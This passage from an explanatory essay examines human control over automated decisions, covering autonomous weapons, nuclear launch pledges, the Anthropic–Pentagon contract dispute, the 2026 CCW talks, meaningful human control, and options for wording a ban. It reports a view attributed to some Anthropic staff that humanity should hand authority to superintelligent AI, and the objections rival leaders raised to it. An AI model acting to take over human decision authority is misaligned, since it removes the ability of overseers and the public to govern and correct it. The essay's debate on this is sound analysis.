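| Munition picks tanks in a formation chosen by an officer | Apparently not | No |
| Drone looks for propane tanks at a petrol station | Yes | Yes, because the station isn't military by nature |
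| Drones attack any soldier in a field | Yes | Yes, because they target people |

The September text would forbid the last two only if the attack, or the weapon itself, broke the laws of war. The propane drone may well have broken them. The attack near Bakhmut might have been lawful if nobody but soldiers could have been in the field.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States already has an internal rule, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. It is best known for requiring that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) cites the version of 25 January 2023.

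The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Senior officials must approve many proposed ones before development and again before use, but some are exempt, including some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast for people to handle. *Automating Death* (2025) quotes a further requirement that a weapon must stop or "seek additional human operator input" if it can't finish an attack within the time its commander and operator intended.

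American officials have long defended "appropriate" as a flexible word, because a ship under missile attack needs a different kind of control from a drone over a town. The Phalanx supports their argument. But the same department writes the standard, judges whether a weapon meets it and can rewrite it without asking Congress. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues instead for "meaningful human control", which sounds stricter but also leaves open how long an officer must look at a target.

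### Who may launch a nuclear weapon

Governments have found it easier to promise human control over nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use them. In November 2024 President Biden and China's President Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political commitments with no inspections to verify them.

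The 2022 pledge is the stronger one because the word "informing" extends it beyond the final decision. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would probably have involved far more than five. He had no authority to launch, but he stopped a false report from reaching his superiors as a confirmed attack. A pledge that covers only the final decision would allow software to replace Petrov, leaving a president to decide within minutes based on the software's report.

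These governments also give up little by making the pledges. A nuclear power gains almost nothing from launching a few seconds sooner, and its leaders have strong reasons to keep the decision for themselves. On a battlefield with heavy radio jamming, by contrast, a drone that needs a pilot's approval may be useless.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI companies to permit any lawful use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in February 2026, arguing that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for national defence, so he did not object to machine decisions in principle.

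The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use, and that a private company should not dictate how the military uses what it buys. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A judge in California ruled for the company in March, and an appeals court in Washington ruled against it in April. Both rulings concerned only interim measures.

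Each side had a reasonable argument. Voters can't remove a company's chief executive, and an army can hardly stop during an operation to check a supplier's terms. On the other hand, American law has no general ban on autonomous weapons, so terms permitting "any lawful use" would allow them. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, reached during the dispute, barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy required human control. The strength of that limit depends on the department's policy, Directive 3000.09, which does not require a human to approve every attack.

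Anthropic's limit was firmer but narrow. It would not have prevented Claude from helping Maven identify points of interest, as long as people still approved the strikes.

### What the conference agreed

By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. They included 70 of the parties to the CCW, a majority of its membership, but the convention works by consensus, so any one party can block a decision. The parties met in November for a five-day review conference, and *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank. It began as a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday it had become a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including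 prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were removed within 90 minutes.

The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle whether it will be legally binding or what it will forbid. The agreement at least keeps Russia and the United States in the talks, which can start from the September text. Because the instrument requires consensus, either country can still veto it.

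Russia had explained its reasons in September, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. It said that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI, that such weapons could make war less harmful, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States also holds that existing law is enough. Turkey accepted the September text on the understanding that it creates no new obligations and does not require constant human control.

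Austria replied that different national interpretations could undermine the law, and that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would resolve nothing. The first point answers Russia's last argument well, because if each state chose its own methods of control, one army could require an hour's review and another a single click. The ICRC adds that states should act before the weapons spread, as they did when they banned blinding lasers in 1995. That precedent offers only limited encouragement, because few armies had much use for blinding lasers, whereas both sides in Ukraine want drones that keep working when the enemy jams their signals.

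Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules must now look outside the CCW. SIPRI's researchers note that the UN General Assembly can adopt decisions by a two-thirds majority, but they doubt that a treaty would achieve much without the large military powers. Governments negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines outside the CCW after consensus there had produced weaker rules, and more than 160 states joined. But Russia and the United States never did, and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave.

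## The case for and against a fixed line

Supporters of a fixed line against machine decisions argue that a vague rule fails sooner under pressure than a clear one. Even a clear rule can fail, as when Finland, Poland and the Baltic states felt threatened and decided to leave the treaty banning landmines. Critics doubt that a fixed line protects anyone, because humans often sign decisions that software has in effect made.

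### What a line could protect

A rule that no treatment starts without a doctor's order is quick to teach, and an inspector can check compliance against a log. Under a standard such as "appropriate human judgment", someone must decide what was appropriate in each case, often after a patient or prisoner has been harmed. A rule also helps junior staff. If it forbids letting software pick targets, a lieutenant can refuse to do so without having to win an argument with a colonel about error rates.

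Fixed rules are easy to enforce because they depend on something visible, such as a signature. For the same reason, a hospital can obey such a rule and still defeat its purpose. Illinois's ban on AI that counsels a therapist's clients is simple but avoids this weakness, because it forbids exactly what worried legislators.

A fixed line may also resist gradual erosion. A hospital might first let an AI make suggestions, then let it act with staff approval, and later let it act unless staff veto the decision. Each step may seem small and sensible. The economist Thomas Schelling made a similar point about poison gas in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Enemies could recognise "no gas" as a limit without negotiating, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom.

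The value of this protection depends on how likely the slide is. Suppose a ban keeps a safer machine out of use, and 10 more people die each year as a result. Suppose also that without the ban, there is some yearly chance that increasingly loose use leads to a disaster that kills 500 people. The ban saves lives on average only if that chance is above 2 per cent (10 ÷ 500), and nobody has measured it. Implanted defibrillators have acted alone for decades without making people relaxed about machines that kill. But the officers who described Lavender said that the Israeli army soon stopped requiring checks of individual names.

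Some people object to machine killing on grounds of dignity, however accurate the machine is. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons in 2013, partly because a machine cannot consider whether a particular person has to die. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that killing someone lawfully requires human judgment, much as a fair trial does. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) separates this objection from the practical one that robots can't reliably tell civilians from fighters, which better software could answer.

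Yet an artillery crew firing at map coordinates doesn't consider its victims individually either, and an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds hardly does. So dignity seems to require attention to each person, which a signature doesn't guarantee. The dignity argument is stronger in court than on the battlefield. A defendant can speak to a judge, who can show mercy and has to give reasons. If software set the sentence, the defendant would lose that hearing, even if the sentence were the same.

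The last argument for a line concerns blame. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that an autonomous weapon could commit a war crime for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, a problem called the *responsibility gap*. The programmers may have warned about the weapon's limits, the commander could not predict what it would do, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain how this could happen without anyone meaning harm. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, and the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training.

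One reply is that a commander who launches a weapon without understanding it has already acted recklessly and can be held responsible for it. The law can also make a manufacturer pay compensation without proof that anyone deserves blame. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that philosophers disagree about whether responsibility gaps exist.

Requiring a human approver may not close the gap in responsibility. Kozlovski discusses a hiring manager, Herbert, who rejects an applicant called April on the advice of an accredited program. Herbert has good reason to trust the program and could not have known that it is biased against Black women. He made the decision, but he can't explain why the program recommended rejecting her. This is decision support, yet nobody can properly answer to April for what happened.

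### What a line could miss

A ban on machines making the final decision does not cover the choices that shape it, such as the score at which a defendant becomes "high risk". Baum and Laux distinguish whether a particular decision was acceptable from whether someone has properly limited the decisions a system can make. Having a person approve each decision addresses only the first question. A law could address both by requiring a public body to set and publish the thresholds, as happened with the aims of the British liver scheme. But that law would govern who instructs the machine, and it could still permit a great deal of delegation.

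An organisation can also satisfy a ban by appointing someone who approves decisions in name only, and it sometimes has a legal incentive to do so. Wilson and colleagues point to a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, that excluded systems in which a human played a role. This gave companies a reason to say that a human was in the loop without saying what the human did. Defenders of a fixed line can answer that better wording might fix this.

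A more basic objection is that a fixed line may cause deaths. A law meant to improve safety could require a hospital to keep a reviewer like A in the earlier example, who added 18.5 errors per 1,000 cases. Supporters can reply that machines often do worse in use than in tests, and that a human may notice a failure nobody thought to test for. These are good reasons to require evidence from real use, but they no longer justify a permanent ban once that evidence exists.

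A fixed line might also distract people from asking whether to use the tool at all. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a human to make up for an algorithm's weakness without asking how the two will work together. The result can be "the worst of both worlds", in which the human slows the machine down and adds bias, while the machine's speed leaves the human no time for judgment.

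Crootof and colleagues take no side on which decisions people should delegate, partly because they disagree among themselves. They observe that regulators often respond to doubts about delegating a serious decision by putting a human in the loop, which can leave the original doubt unanswered. Green makes a similar complaint, that oversight rules make flawed tools look acceptable. Crootof and colleagues also list purposes for a human other than correcting errors, including protecting dignity, justifying the decision, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. A judge who makes predictions slightly worse might still be worth having for those reasons. A law that requires a human should therefore specify the human's purpose, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the arrangement is working.

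### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026, AI company leaders argued about the downsides of keeping humans in charge. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some of Anthropic's staff think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing disasters or curing disease, refusing to let it take over becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare handing over authority to letting cars drive themselves once statistics show that they are safer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He has also said that people will want to keep control of many decisions, including some that AI would make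 better.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. According to Castro, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Critics told Mills that giving up some decisions would be a slippery slope to giving up free will.

Amodei replied that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He compared this to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei still thought giving AI more freedom in tasks such as driving was often desirable and would "save a lot of lives". Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kinds of products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does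 not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

All these companies sell systems that do more and more work without people, so their leaders' statements are weak evidence of where they would stop. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task helps with driving and medicine, but not with sentencing, which is both a task and an act of government. If legitimacy matters more than efficiency, as he says, a program's greater accuracy would not be reason enough to replace a judge. His rivals' position is no easier to apply, since "human control" does not settle whether a defibrillator may act by itself.

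### Tracking and tracing

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, but without a detailed theory. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer one that judges control without asking whether someone approved each action. It starts from a philosophical account of when people control their own behaviour, in which someone is responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is truly their own. A person acting under a powerful drug may fail both tests.

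Their first condition, *tracking*, requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) calls these two parts reason-tracking and world-tracking. For a weapon, world-tracking means the system would detect children at the target if they were there, and would not report any if there were none. Reason-tracking means its behaviour would change if the commander had good reason to call off the attack.

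Accuracy in a test is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that was very good at telling wolves from huskies in photographs. It had learned to detect the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The reported error at Minab was also a failure of world-tracking, because the building had become a school but the recommendation to attack it had not changed.

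The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may hold them responsible for it. This person need not act at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is still responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, a cardiologist can answer for a defibrillator's settings months after choosing them.

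Approval is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control. Control also doesn't make a system's use right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions for control, and is guilty for that reason.

The definition requires a system to respond to human reasons "demonstrably and verifiably", but only parts of it are easy to verify. Testers can check world-tracking by changing the facts, for example by showing the program huskies in snow or giving targeting software out-of-date records, though they would still have to decide how much reliability is enough. Reason-tracking is harder to check because people have several reasons at once. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a system can follow its immediate instructions perfectly and still fail the deeper purpose behind them. Software that keeps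 rehabilitation stays to a predicted length might fail in this way if patients go home before they can manage the stairs.

Kozlovski adds that reasons often don't settle a choice. If there are good reasons to give a liver to either of two patients, no test can show that the software picked the right one. An explanation that mentions only the chosen patient's age or health won't help the doctor justify choosing that patient over the other. The doctor may also be less inclined to challenge a recommendation when neither option is clearly better.

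To check tracing, an auditor could ask a named person to predict how the system would behave in unfamiliar cases. That would test their understanding but not whether they feel responsible. Researchers have tried to study both conditions in cars. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites interviews with 103 Tesla users that revealed gaps between what drivers expected and what happened, but notes that the method locates failures without giving a compliance score.

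George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 drivers in a simulator. On every automated trip, the car steered towards a motorcycle without warning, and the driver had to prevent a crash. The drivers then rated how much they had felt in control, how responsible they had felt, and how well they thought the car understood their intentions. The more the driver and the automation pulled the wheel against each other, the less the driver felt understood. This links a feeling to something measurable, but people can feel in control when they aren't. The analysts working with Claude Code, for instance, often thought that the agent's recommendation was mainly their own.

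George and colleagues call their results preliminary. Liu and Xu (2025) strongly support meaningful human control in *Human-controllable AI*, but concede that the concept is too unclear for direct use in law. For now, tracking and tracing are better as questions for designers and investigators than as the wording of a ban.

### Four ways to word the ban

Liu and Xu would let AI only support high-risk decisions, with humans always making the final choice. A legislator could turn that principle into at least four different rules:

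- *bare approval*: no output takes effect until a person approves it;
- *equipped approval*: the person must also have enough time, information and authority to refuse;
- *proven approval*: the organisation must show that its approvers change outcomes;
- *barred tasks*: software may not do certain things at all, whoever signs.

In the table, the disputed accounts of Cigna and Lavender are treated as accurate, and only approval given case by case counts. For barred tasks, the table is based on an assumed law against software that singles out people to kill or imprison.

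| Case | Bare approval | Equipped approval | Proven approval | Barred tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening triage | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Allows |
| Implanted defibrillator | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Allows |
| Risk score at sentencing | Allows | Allows if the judge can examine the score | Unclear | Forbids |
| Bulk insurance denials | Allows | Forbids | Forbids without proof | Allows |
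| Target approved in 20 seconds | Allows | Forbids | Forbids without proof | Forbids if the target is a person |
| Missile defence in automatic mode | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Allows |

A rule that requires only human approval gives the wrong result in most of these cases. It allows the insurance denials and the 20-second target because a person signed off. It forbids the defibrillator and the Swedish screening system, where nobody approved the choice to use one radiologist instead of two. The screening system would pass if the law covered only the decision to recall a woman for tests, because radiologists still made that decision.

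Forbidding automatic missile defence would also be a large change, because more than thirty countries have air, rocket or missile defences that can fire by themselves under human supervision, according to a 2016 count cited by Crootof and colleagues. Still, a ban might have saved the American pilot whom a Patriot system in automatic mode shot down in 2003, but not the British crew whom another Patriot shot down that year, because soldiers approved that shot.

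Legislators could let people give approval in advance, so that a cardiologist's settings or a captain's order would count as approval. That would allow the defibrillator and the ship's gun, but it would also let a commander send out drones to attack any soldier they find, which is what many supporters of a ban most want to prevent.

Equipped approval, which requires reviewers to have enough time and information, prevents the worst sham reviews but requires hiring many more reviewers. The information would have to come from a source other than the software. Otherwise, an officer could spend an hour checking a target against the same outdated record the software used. Even with independent evidence and plenty of time, a doctor may trust a wrong score. Like bare approval, the rule also wrongly forbids machines that act when nobody could approve in time.

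Proven approval comes closest to testing what matters, but a reviewer can change outcomes without improving them. Reviewer A changed many outcomes, and the officers changed some if they removed a few women's names from Lavender's list. The law would therefore need to set minimum rates for catching errors and limits on false overrides. At sentencing, a court could show that judges depart from the score, but often could not show that they were right to. If software does better alone, the hospital can't pass the test however good its doctors are. The rule would then forbid the safest arrangement unless it let the hospital prove that the software does better alone and openly delegate the decision to it.

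A list of barred tasks is the easiest of these rules to enforce, because a barred task stays barred even if a sham approver is added. It allows the defibrillator, the screening system and missile defence. But it would also allow software to recommend attacking a building, as Maven reportedly did at Minab, and an army could evade it by calling a list of suspects a database. The ban on risk scores would also stop courts from using them to keep low-risk offenders out of prison.

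The insurance denials fall outside the fixed line because they do not directly kill or imprison anyone. Legislators could add the denial of medical care to the list, but they would have to decide whether a doctor may still use the software's advice. California allows this, which brings back the problem of the doctor who signs without reading.
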